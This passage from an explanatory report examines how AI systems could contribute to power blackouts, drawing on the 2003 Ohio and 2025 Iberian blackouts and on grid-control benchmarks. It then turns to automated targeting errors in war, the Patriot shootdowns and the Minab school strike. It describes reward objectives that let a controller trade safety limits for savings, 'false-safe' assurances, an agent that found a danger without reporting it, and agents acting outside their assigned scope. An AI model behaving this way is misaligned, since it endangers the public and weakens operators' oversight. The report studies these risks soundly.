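Sammis–Star and thirteen other important lines tripped on relays that engineers had set to detect faults well beyond the end of each line, as a backup to the main protection. Sammis–Star itself had no fault. The Task Force concluded that these relays were the common mode of failure that accelerated the blackout's spread, though they didn't cause it. Without them, each overloaded line might have lasted another 20 or 30 minutes before it sagged into something below it. One smaller line, Dale–West Canton, had carried 160 to 180% of its normal load for about 20 minutes. A delay of that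 length might have given operators time to recognise the emergency, though given how the afternoon had gone, it's hard to be confident that they would have.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout spread through high voltage. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the first event of its kind and the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years. The account below relies mainly on the findings of the 49-member expert panel that investigated it, published in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

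Voltage on the Spanish grid began to vary noticeably at 10:30 that morning. Power and voltage later began to oscillate, swinging rhythmically up and down across the network. Nicholas Etherden, a grid specialist quoted by Digital Substation, says episodes of instability occurred about 30 and 10 minutes before the disturbance. Unchecked oscillations can grow until relays disconnect lines or generators, so the Spanish and French operators followed a joint procedure for damping them.

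The procedure solved the immediate problem, but it also reduced the load on the transmission lines. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, so the voltage rose. It was still within the permitted range, but the operators had less margin before it became too high.

To bring the voltage down, Spain uses shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff connect and disconnect them by hand, and had disconnected some during the oscillations to support the voltage when it dipped. At 12:32 about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected, and there wasn't enough time to connect the rest.

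Power stations didn't make up the difference. Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than their targets. Spanish rules required them to meet those targets only 75% of the time, didn't specify how quickly they should respond, and set no financial penalty for falling short.

Many wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output. For example, a plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 units when its output fell to 50 MW. A sudden drop in output could therefore raise the voltage even when it was already too high and the grid needed the plant to absorb more reactive power.

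Spain also left little room for error. It allowed its main 400-kilovolt network to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and 435 was close to the level at which plants would disconnect. Once they began to do so, the collapse took about half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada, after a transformer trips |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
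| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberian generators lose step with the rest of continental Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:29 | Spain and Portugal are in full blackout |

The last time in the table comes from Digital Substation, which also reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW. The three generation losses in the table add up to 2,010 MW, less than 8% of the Spanish figure. The true generation loss before the collapse was probably larger. A summary of the panel's earlier factual report in Power Peak Digest gives more than 2,500 MW, and thousands of small rooftop-scale solar systems may have added to the loss. Many of them disconnected because of the high voltage, and local network companies could not monitor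 their output in real time.

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose again and more plants reached their limits. Automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal operated as the frequency fell, but ENTSO-E concluded that it couldn't stop a blackout of this kind. Cutting off customers helps when there is too little generation, but here it also reduced the load on the lines and removed customers' equipment that absorbed reactive power, both of which tend to raise the voltage.

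Restoration depended partly on black starts, in which a power station starts without electricity from the grid. Some early attempts failed. By 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest, Spain had eight working islands, or separately powered sections of the grid, that operators could enlarge and reconnect. Portugal had fully restored its transmission system by 00:22 the next morning, about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain had restored its own by 04:00, about 16 hours after the collapse.

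None of the causes that ENTSO-E lists for this blackout involves an AI system either. Ordinary automatic controls kept the renewable plants at a fixed power factor, and ordinary protection systems disconnected them. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the trips didn't comply with the applicable requirements. Some plants disconnected instantly because of a voltage measured away from their grid connection, when they should have stayed connected through a brief rise. People also contributed. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report in *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say* that the investigators criticised grid operators for weak real-time monitoring and found that nobody had identified a risk as the voltage approached critical levels.

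The disaster revived an argument over Spain's dependence on renewable energy. Both sides can cite the sequence of failures, since most of the first plants to disconnect were solar and wind plants, but conventional plants had also failed to control the voltage. In Etherden's view, solar and wind "as such" did not cause the outage. That seems right about the fixed power factor, which was a choice of control setting, and the panel's recommended remedies use existing technology.

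The exact order of events is not fully certain. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's caveats. Some plant owners had no fault recordings, so the panel couldn't establish why their units tripped. Some clocks weren't synchronised accurately enough to order events that happened almost together, and the list of trips may be incomplete. These gaps create doubt about individual plants, but they don't weaken the evidence that voltage rose as generation disconnected.

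According to the operators' calculations, the grid had met the N-1 rule throughout that morning. The first loss, of 355 MW, was not especially large, but the calculations didn't cover a group of plants that would all respond to the same rise in voltage. The second large loss of generation in Spain came 19 seconds after the first, whereas operators in Ohio had an hour between the first important line trip and the point when the blackout could no longer be stopped.

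### Why most disturbances stay small

At 14:02 on the day of the 2003 blackout, another large Ohio line, Stuart–Atlanta in the south of the state, touched a tree and disconnected. The failure disrupted MISO's state estimator, but simulations showed no significant effect on power flow in FirstEnergy's area. The surrounding network carried the extra load, as it does after most failures.

Protective relays usually help, because they can isolate a short circuit before it disturbs a wide area. Most faults on overhead lines are temporary, so many lines reconnect automatically within about half a second. Generator speeds may swing for a few seconds, but on a healthy grid the swings die away and customers notice a flicker at most.

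If the line stays out of service, the N-1 reserve gives operators time to adjust the grid. Control rooms also keep backup computers, and grids run some generators below full output so that they can make up for the lost power if a station fails. Load shedding is the last resort, and operators are reluctant to order it while they still hope to solve the problem another way.

Distance and the shape of the network also limit a cascade. Swings in voltage and current weaken as they travel, and dense networks of very high-voltage lines absorb them better than a few long lines. In 2003, such networks in Pennsylvania and southern Ohio helped halt the spread. Most of New England separated from the failing area with enough generation to keep its power on. In 2025, the lines to France disconnected, which left Spain and Portugal without outside support, but the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.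 An automatic disconnection can therefore spread a blackout or contain it, depending on which line trips and when.

Relays also protect the machines that operators will need after a blackout. A generator that disconnects in time can restart within hours, while a broken turbine may take far longer to replace. Simply making relays more tolerant would therefore risk turning a short loss of supply into a long one. Engineers can instead coordinate the settings so that load shedding acts before generators disconnect and relays allow for brief overloads.

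These defences work best when failures are independent. Suppose three lines each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of tripping in a given hour. If the trips were independent, all three would trip in the same hour about once in a billion hours, or once in 114,000 years. But that calculation doesn't apply on a hot, still afternoon when there are overgrown trees beneath all three lines and each trip adds load to the remaining lines. The Task Force advised planners to treat several failures in one area as probably connected, and to study them together in advance.

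## How could an AI system start or spread a blackout?

An AI system could contribute to a blackout in at least five ways. It could forecast too little demand, mislead the control room, mishandle an unfamiliar situation, pursue an objective that leaves out a safety limit, or fail at the same moment as many similar systems. AI isn't known to have caused a blackout, so the evidence for concern comes from blackouts that conventional software and automatic equipment helped cause, and from simulations in which AI controllers often failed to keep the power on. An AI error would rarely cause a blackout unless a safeguard also failed.

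### A forecast that leaves too little reserve

Grid operators schedule more capacity than the forecast calls for, and this reserve has to cover both forecast errors and breakdowns.

A region might expect demand of 40,000 MW on a winter evening and schedule 43,000 MW of capacity. If demand turns out to be 42,000 MW, the region still has 1,000 MW to spare. If the forecast is right but a 1,200 MW power station breaks down, it has 1,800 MW to spare. If demand reaches 42,000 MW and the station also breaks down, the region is 200 MW short.

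The operators can still import power, pay large customers to stop work, or cut off 200 MW of demand in a controlled way. A wider blackout would require later forecasts to leave the error uncorrected, the reserve to run out, the staff to delay load shedding until the frequency fell, and automatic load shedding then to fail. A shortage of this kind usually develops over hours, so people have more time to correct it than they would have with a faulty controller.

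The worst forecast errors coincide with other problems on the grid. A model trained on mild winters may underestimate demand throughout a severe cold spell, when power stations are also more likely to break down. Neighbouring regions may have no spare power to export, especially if their forecasts rely on the same weather data.

The wording of a prompt can also cause errors when a language model makes forecasts. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares three language models with a small neural network at forecasting wind power. In forecasts three hours ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average error of 141 kilowatts with one prompt and 1,102 with another, while the neural network's average error was 145. But the second prompt gave Claude its best results at 48 hours. A utility that tested prompts at only one time range could easily choose a bad prompt for another range.

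### Advice that is wrong or missing

Control-room staff know the state of the grid almost entirely through their tools. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) warn in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that the failure of a tool can leave staff unable to do some of their work. Staff must compare the results of separate programs themselves, and some emergency tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in their career.

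An AI assistant that ranked alarms and summarised outages could help with much of this, but it could also put an important alarm at the bottom of the list. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* describes a related weakness: when an assistant's working notes on a task grow too long, the software may drop or paraphrase some of them, which silently corrupts the assistant's later reasoning.

An operator can check wrong advice from an AI system but may not notice when advice is missing. FirstEnergy's staff missed a similar failure in Ohio in 2003, when their alarms failed silently and they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

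*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false-safe" for an unsupported assurance that a dangerous situation is secure. For such an assurance to cause a blackout, the conventional N-1 simulation would also have to miss the danger, or staff would have to ignore its warning. The grid would then have to lose the particular component whose failure the AI assistant had overlooked.

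Cassiadoro and colleagues say that control-room staff will accept a new tool only if they can take manual control when it malfunctions. But manual control prevents an accident only if the staff notice the malfunction and still know how to do the tool's work themselves.

### A controller in unfamiliar conditions

With closed-loop control, an AI error can change the grid before anyone has read it. The following example is hypothetical.

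A controller has learned in simulation to relieve a busy line by sending some of its power over two parallel lines. One hot evening, one of the parallel lines is out for repair, but the data feed still shows it as working. The controller shifts power as usual, and the remaining parallel line receives twice the expected extra load and trips. The pattern of measurements is now unlike anything in the training data, but the model still produces an output, which may disconnect another line.

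Two safeguards are meant to prevent this, but both could fail. A conventional program can simulate each proposed action and reject any that would overload a line. In this example, the simulation would use the same wrong line status as the controller, so it would approve the first action. The controller can also hand over to fixed rules when its inputs no longer resemble its training data, but the switch might come too late because each measurement can look normal when only the combination is new.

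Staff could take over from an AI controller if they had time, but the Iberian grid collapse lasted only about half a minute. AI agents in other fields have acted outside their assigned scope in 2026, so separate software should limit what an AI grid controller can do.

### An objective without a safety limit

Researchers usually train AI grid controllers with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. If the reward doesn't account for a limit, training doesn't teach the program to stay within it.

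The omitted limit could be the N-1 rule. In the three-line example, a controller trained only on cost and line ratings might send 900 MW to the city because the power stations at the far end were cheap. This would save money and keep every line within its rating, but the city would lose its supply when one of the lines tripped.

Adding the limit to the reward may not be enough. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a set of standard tests for grid controllers, use a reward with three parts:

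reward = α × survival + β × line capacity + η × cost

The survival term rewards the controller for keeping the grid running. The line-capacity term is higher when lines have spare capacity and falls when they are overloaded. The cost term, which is zero or negative, penalises energy losses and changes to power stations' output. The weights α, β and η set the importance of each term.

The controller's reward is a sum, so a large enough saving can outweigh the penalty for an overload. If the controller loses 5 points for an overload and 8 for changing a power station's output to prevent it, it scores higher by letting the line overheat. To enforce the line's limit regardless of the saving, engineers need a separate program that rejects any action that would break it. This trade-off can cause a blackout only if that program is missing or incomplete. It may well be incomplete if the same people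 wrote both the reward and the program and overlooked the same danger each time.

### Many controllers that act alike

On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid almost at once. Ordinary protective equipment, not AI, controlled the disconnection, and it responded to the same disturbance in much the same way at each data centre.

NERC's *Incident Review* traces the event to a lightning arrester that failed on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 p.m. Most line faults are temporary, so automatic equipment at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, but this fault was permanent. The failure and the reconnection attempts caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's relays handled all of them correctly.

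Data centres have batteries to carry them through such dips, and many return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. Some, however, switch to backup power if they detect three disturbances within about a minute, and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) calls this approach "3 strikes you're out". When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

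With less demand, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 cycles a second, and the voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, which supply reactive power. NERC concluded that neither rise had endangered the grid. The Data Center Dynamics headline *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* therefore seems too strong, though it shows how many sites responded together.

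Grid operators had not anticipated how much demand the two automatic rules could remove together. Each rule made sense separately, because reconnecting a line usually restores normal service and counting disturbances protects computers from an unreliable supply.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the regional grid, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Virginia out of service. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the voltage on the grid. The high voltage then caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to switch too. Similar feedback spread the Iberian blackout, though in that case power stations disconnected rather than data centres.

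PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two groups combined. Operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for PJM, calls it the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. He thinks the likely cause was poor "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. The findings are still preliminary. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to write reliability standards for data centres, but PJM does not expect the ride-through requirements until 2027.

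AI controllers could produce a similar event if they shared a fault. Suppose 100 battery sites each have a controller with a 1% chance per day of failing and dropping 20 MW. If the controllers fail independently, the probability that ten or more fail on the same day is the sum, for every k from 10 to 100, of

C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k controllers out of 100. The sum is about 0.000000076, or one in 13 million. If a single shared fault governs all the controllers, all 2,000 MW go at once on 1% of days. The table adds a case in which only one failure in a hundred at each site comes from the shared fault.

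| Cause of the failures | Average loss per day | Chance per day of losing 200 MW or more | How often to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 20 MW | About 1 in 13 million | Once in 36,000 years |
| 99% independent, 1% shared | 20 MW | About 1 in 10,000 | Once in 27 years |
| All shared | 20 MW | 1 in 100 | Three or four times a year |

Records from a single site would show the same 1% failure rate in all three cases. Telling the cases apart requires comparing the dates of failures at many sites, and with a 1% shared part, even that comparison might show nothing unusual for decades.

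Controllers can share a fault if they run the same model, receive the same update or depend on the same weather feed. Buying from different suppliers helps less if the suppliers trained their models on the same data. Some AI agents save lessons from one task to use in the next, and *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* warns that a faulty lesson would affect every later run.

The last safeguard against a simultaneous failure is the grid's ability to absorb it. Planners size reserves for the losses they expect, and NERC notes that they have historically prepared for large losses of generation but not for sudden losses of demand on this scale.

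### The power-network competitions

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a program can't safely learn on a real grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that researchers have to train it in simulation. The French transmission operator RTE started a series of competitions to encourage such research, called Learning to Run a Power Network and held from 2019 to 2023.

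The first challenge used a grid with 14 substations. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) concludes that programs could control the layout of a grid in real time, but that an "important gap to optimality" remained. The organisers made the task much harder in 2020. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) analyse the results in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*.

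Each team submitted an agent, a program that ran the simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps. The agent could switch lines and rearrange connections inside substations, which cost little, or change the output of power stations, which cost more. It had over 70,000 possible switching actions. A line disconnected automatically if it stayed overloaded too long, and the agent had to wait several hours before reconnecting it. The run ended in a "blackout" as soon as any substation could no longer meet its customers' demand.

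The organisers tested the agents on 24 different weeks. An agent scored −100 for a blackout at the start, 0 for doing as well as a program that never acted, and 80 for avoiding a blackout all week. It could earn up to 20 more points by reducing costs.

The contest had two tracks. In the robustness track, a simulated opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, the agents were tested on mixtures of power stations that had not appeared in training. The Chinese company Baidu won both, with average scores of 59 and 51.

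Every leading agent failed to complete the same nine of the 24 weeks in the robustness track and the same seven of the 24 in the adaptability track. Even the winner therefore had a blackout in more than a third of the robustness weeks, when lines came under attack. Almost all of those nine weeks were in winter, when demand was high and the lines had less spare capacity.

The scores don't isolate the effect of the attacks, because the two tracks used grids of different sizes. But Marot and colleagues compared the agents with those from an earlier contest and found that training against the opponent made agents more robust and improved their performance. Controllers can evidently learn to cope with some failures if they encounter them in training.

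In the adaptability track, agents had trained on grids that got between 10% and 30% of their power from renewable sources. All seven unfinished weeks had a high renewable share, either 27% or 32%. The 32% share was only slightly outside the training range, and 27% was within it, so the agents struggled partly because the conditions were harder and not only because they were new.

Machine learning's advantage over conventional programs varied by track. Baidu's agent won the robustness track with 59 points, while the best conventional program came fifth with 41. Baidu also won the adaptability track, with 51 points to 49 for a conventional program that simulated the effects of 200 well-chosen actions and picked among them. Every team in the top ten simulated actions before choosing one, including those that used reinforcement learning. No team won the extra points for cutting costs. *Reinforcement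 learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes an example agent that the organisers supplied for the 2022 contest, which combined hand-written rules with a trained model.

### Reinforcement learning since 2025

RL2Grid uses the same simulation software as the competitions, but its agents must keep the grid running for a month. Marchesini and colleagues developed it with grid operators in France, Britain and Germany. They tested several common learning methods, alone and with simple rules based on operators' practice. The table gives the results for one method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with a limited set of switching actions to choose from. Each figure is the average share of the month that the grid survived.

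| Simulated grid | PPO alone | PPO, acting only when a line exceeds 95% of capacity | The same, with a rule that restores the original layout afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, with maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with maintenance and random line losses | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, with maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with maintenance, random line losses and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

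A controller that nearly always kept the smallest grid running lasted less than nine days, on average, on each of the others. The simple rules improved its results on every grid. These tests probably understate what reinforcement learning can do, because Marchesini and colleagues chose basic methods and limited each training run to 48 hours.

Marchesini and colleagues also trained a version of PPO with extra penalties for overloads, for failing to meet demand and for splitting the grid into islands. Even on the 14-substation grid, it performed poorly and often broke the safety limits despite the penalties. Its overloads were more severe than those of controllers trained without them. The researchers suspect that the extra demands made it harder for the program to learn anything useful.

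A later test had a better result, though only on the 14-substation grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapted AlphaZero, a program known for playing board games, to control the grid. When a line nears its limit, the resulting controller simulates sequences of actions. It kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of a 28-day period, compared with 91.80% for an improved version of PPO. A program that never acted kept it running for 10.5% of the period, and a basic learning method for only 1.1%.

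Even 98.43% would be poor for a real grid. If the failed runs ended halfway through on average, about 3% of all runs failed, which is roughly one blackout every two and a half years. The figure also averages the best point in each of four training runs, so it may overstate the controller's performance.

The choice of reward mattered greatly. The best controller was rewarded simply for survival, while the same approach survived only about 56% of the period when its reward combined several aims. Baidu's winning agent in 2020 was also rewarded for survival time alone. Such a reward may be easier to learn from, but it gives the same score to a grid with plenty of spare capacity and one that barely stays up. Somewhat reassuringly, Marchesini and colleagues found that their successful agents tended to keep more capacity free on the lines.

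Zetto and colleagues conclude that "pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient" and recommend combining it with rules based on engineering knowledge. Their controller learned fastest when it received only the load on each line, but on a real grid, a controller without voltage readings could miss the kind of voltage problem that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

### Language-model agents on grid tasks

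Language models do badly when they have to work out the physics of a grid themselves. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on calculating the flow of power in several standard test grids. On a grid with 14 nodes, their average error per line was between 2 and 5 MW. With 118 nodes, it was between 54 and 99 MW, and GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5.4. When the models could call a conventional program to solve the equations, the average error was less than 0.003 MW.

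The same work also tested scheduling, using 20 days of data from an electric-car charging site that could draw at most 50 kilowatts. A conventional optimiser's schedules cost an average of $100.83 a day. Schedules from GPT-4o, an older model, cost $95.29, but their average peak was 77 kilowatts, far above the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6's schedules cost only $62.84, mainly because they left many cars short of charge. Judged by cost alone, both models' schedules would have looked better than the optimiser's. When the models used the optimiser as a tool, they matched its results on all 20 days.

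An agent with access to tools may still test the wrong failures. Mylonas and colleagues gave language-model agents a task similar to the security studies engineers run on a grid. The test grid had 46 lines and other connections, so there were 1,035 ways to lose two at once. The agents could test only 80 of these pairs and had to report the 20 that would do the most harm.

GPT-5.5 found an average of 30% of the 20 worst pairs across eight versions of the grid. A simple conventional method, which tested the most heavily loaded pairs first, found 52%. Choosing pairs at random found 8%, and three smaller language models found between 1% and 8%. GPT-5.5's results varied widely between versions of the grid, while the conventional method found the single worst pair every time.

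One of the smaller models, Command-R, found 13% of the worst cases but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. In a control room, that would be a case of missing advice, because the assistant would have found a danger without reporting it. None of the language-model agents tried to change the grid to reduce the danger, although they had a tool for doing so.

On a grid this small, a computer could test all 1,035 pairs. Choosing well matters more on a large grid, since one with 5,000 lines has about 12.5 million pairs.

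Agents have done better at fixing problems that have already been identified. *Grid-Agent* (2025) tested six language models on simulated grids with overloaded lines, bad voltages or disconnected areas. The models could operate switches, add batteries or cut off some customers. Four of the six solved every case, including one with 29 simultaneous problems. The two smallest models solved 63% and 44% of the cases. The tests used grids of at most 69 nodes and did not compare the models' solutions with a conventional optimiser's, so they don't show whether a grid company would benefit from using a language model.

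### What the simulations leave out

The competitions and RL2Grid simulate the grid in five-minute steps. The whole Iberian collapse took less than one step, so good scores are weak evidence that an AI system can handle fast changes in voltage and frequency. Mylonas and colleagues used a simplified model that omits voltage. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) says research on AI agents for studying how a grid behaves from moment to moment is "still at early stage".

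Real transmission grids may also have thousands of nodes, and RL2Grid's data are synthetic. Marchesini and colleagues point out that RL2Grid disconnects lines at random, whereas the N-1 rule requires checking the loss of each component. A controller could therefore score well while leaving the grid exposed to a loss that never occurred during the test.

Other simplifications make the simulated controllers look worse than they would be in practice. In the competitions, a run ended when a single substation lost supply, whereas a real operator might cut off a few customers to save everyone else. The organisers also chose difficult weeks, and no human could step in. For these reasons, the failure rates cannot predict how often real blackouts would occur. A company would probably not install a controller that failed a third of its tests, so the greater worry is one that passes them all and then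 meets something the simulator left out.

### Can conventional checks block unsafe actions?

Many engineers would reply that an AI controller doesn't have to be reliable if conventional software checks everything it does. The experiments offer considerable support for this view. Language models that used conventional solvers avoided the large errors they made alone. Grid-Agent tries each action on a simulated copy of the grid, checks the result, and reverses any plan that doesn't help. *Grid-Orch* (2026) lets a language model operate a grid simulator only through 36 approved tools, so the model can't run commands of its own. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* recommends stricter safeguards, such as requiring a person's approval, for tools that change something than for tools that only read data.

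Such checks work best when a controller proposes a specific action, the data are correct and there is time to simulate the result. If a controller proposes disconnecting a line and this would overload a neighbouring line, a sound check will stop it. Such checks would catch many of the errors that a cost-driven objective or an unfamiliar situation might cause.

A check can still miss dangers that its model leaves out. The Iberian grid, for example, met the N-1 rule by its operators' calculations and still collapsed. Grid-Agent can reverse a mistake in its simulated copy of a grid, but a company can't rely on doing so on a real grid, because other equipment may disconnect before the controller can undo its action.

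Checks on actions also do little to catch omissions. If a forecast is too low, or an assistant leaves out a dangerous pair of lines, the checks have no unsafe command to reject. Someone has to repeat the work independently to find the error, which uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Problems are hardest for such a check to catch when controllers act alike. In the example of the 100 battery sites, each controller might request to disconnect 20 MW, and each request might pass a test of its effect on the local network. A check that assessed each site separately would approve all 100 requests, and the grid would lose 2,000 MW. To prevent this, the checking software would need data on the other 99 controllers' planned actions.

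## What has gone wrong with automated and AI systems in war?

Armed forces already use automated systems and AI to decide what to attack, and some errors have killed people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft that their software had misidentified. In 2026, US missiles destroyed an Iranian school that a targeting database listed as a military site. The same year, a chatbot's mistake led the US military to prepare to board a Chinese ship, and a Russian drone that reportedly chose its own target killed three civilians in Ukraine. How much AI was responsible varies a good deal from case to case, and secrecy makes it hard to judge in the recent ones.

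### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its software tracks what the radar detects, classifies each object as an aircraft or a type of missile, and works out which ones to engage. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member must order each launch. In automatic mode, the software launches missiles unless somebody stops it. Engineers wrote the classification rules by hand, so the Patriot accidents involved automation that predates modern AI.

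On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no valid reply. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming for them and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

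The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked the codes for one type of identification signal and had no direct link to its headquarters. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

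On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Commanders had tightened their control over launches by then. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the accident in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer told the battery to make its launchers ready. Nobody ordered it to fire, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew could have prevented the first accident by holding fire, but somebody had to intervene to prevent this one.

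Figures in a 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, help explain how Patriot could shoot down two friendly aircraft in a few weeks even though it rarely made mistakes. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions over a region with some 60 batteries, so the batteries had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would produce two such errors on average.

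The board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews learned to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but most of what crews saw over Iraq was friendly. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving operators more control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, similarly criticised "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He thought routine drills had not prepared crews to judge when the software was wrong.

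More human control also has risks. The board judged eight of the nine ballistic-missile engagements to be confirmed successes, and a crew that stopped to investigate every track might have let a real missile through. The problem may have continued after the 2003 war. In a later friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, the general consensus blamed a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. But anonymous sources in another newspaper blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

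### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the causes. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

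Counts of the dead differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the general prosecutor in Minab, who in April counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and a teacher's unborn child. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026). The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* put the toll at at least 175. The US government had not confirmed any figure when Fox News published *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* in March.

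The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to The Week, the school was separated from the base in 2015. Satellite images indicate that the dividing walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. The school also had a public website, and online maps labelled it as a school.

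At least one US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. The database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

### How Maven fits into a strike

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications, into one picture of a battlefield. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains how commanders use the current version. They can request a list of a particular kind of target, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. The system then suggests which unit should attack a target, with what weapons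 and from what direction. After a strike, it can use damage reports to draw up a new list within minutes.

Maven has included Claude, Anthropic's language model, since late 2024. US forces used Anthropic's tools in the first strikes on Iran, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). No public account appears to show that Claude played any part in listing the school.

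Before the war, staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, entered the Minab site into Maven along with other possible targets. The site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally review a target before a strike, and any of them might have spotted the mistake.

Several safeguards had weakened. The Los Angeles Times reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. A review was customary but not mandatory, and might not have uncovered the error.

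Staff also ignored warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays a CNN report based on three sources. The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, but the sources said officials bypassed them for "expediency". Analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. One source said a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at Minab, but its findings never reached the database.

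This is hard to reconcile with another finding in the Los Angeles Times. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, and investigators said they relied too much on its AI. If Maven showed the alerts that CNN's sources describe, the staff were warned, at least about the age of the data. If the alerts appeared in a different program, people using Maven may have been reassured by the lack of warnings there, much as FirstEnergy's operators were reassured by the lack of alarms in 2003. The public accounts don't establish where the alerts appeared.

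### Did people or AI cause the Minab strike?

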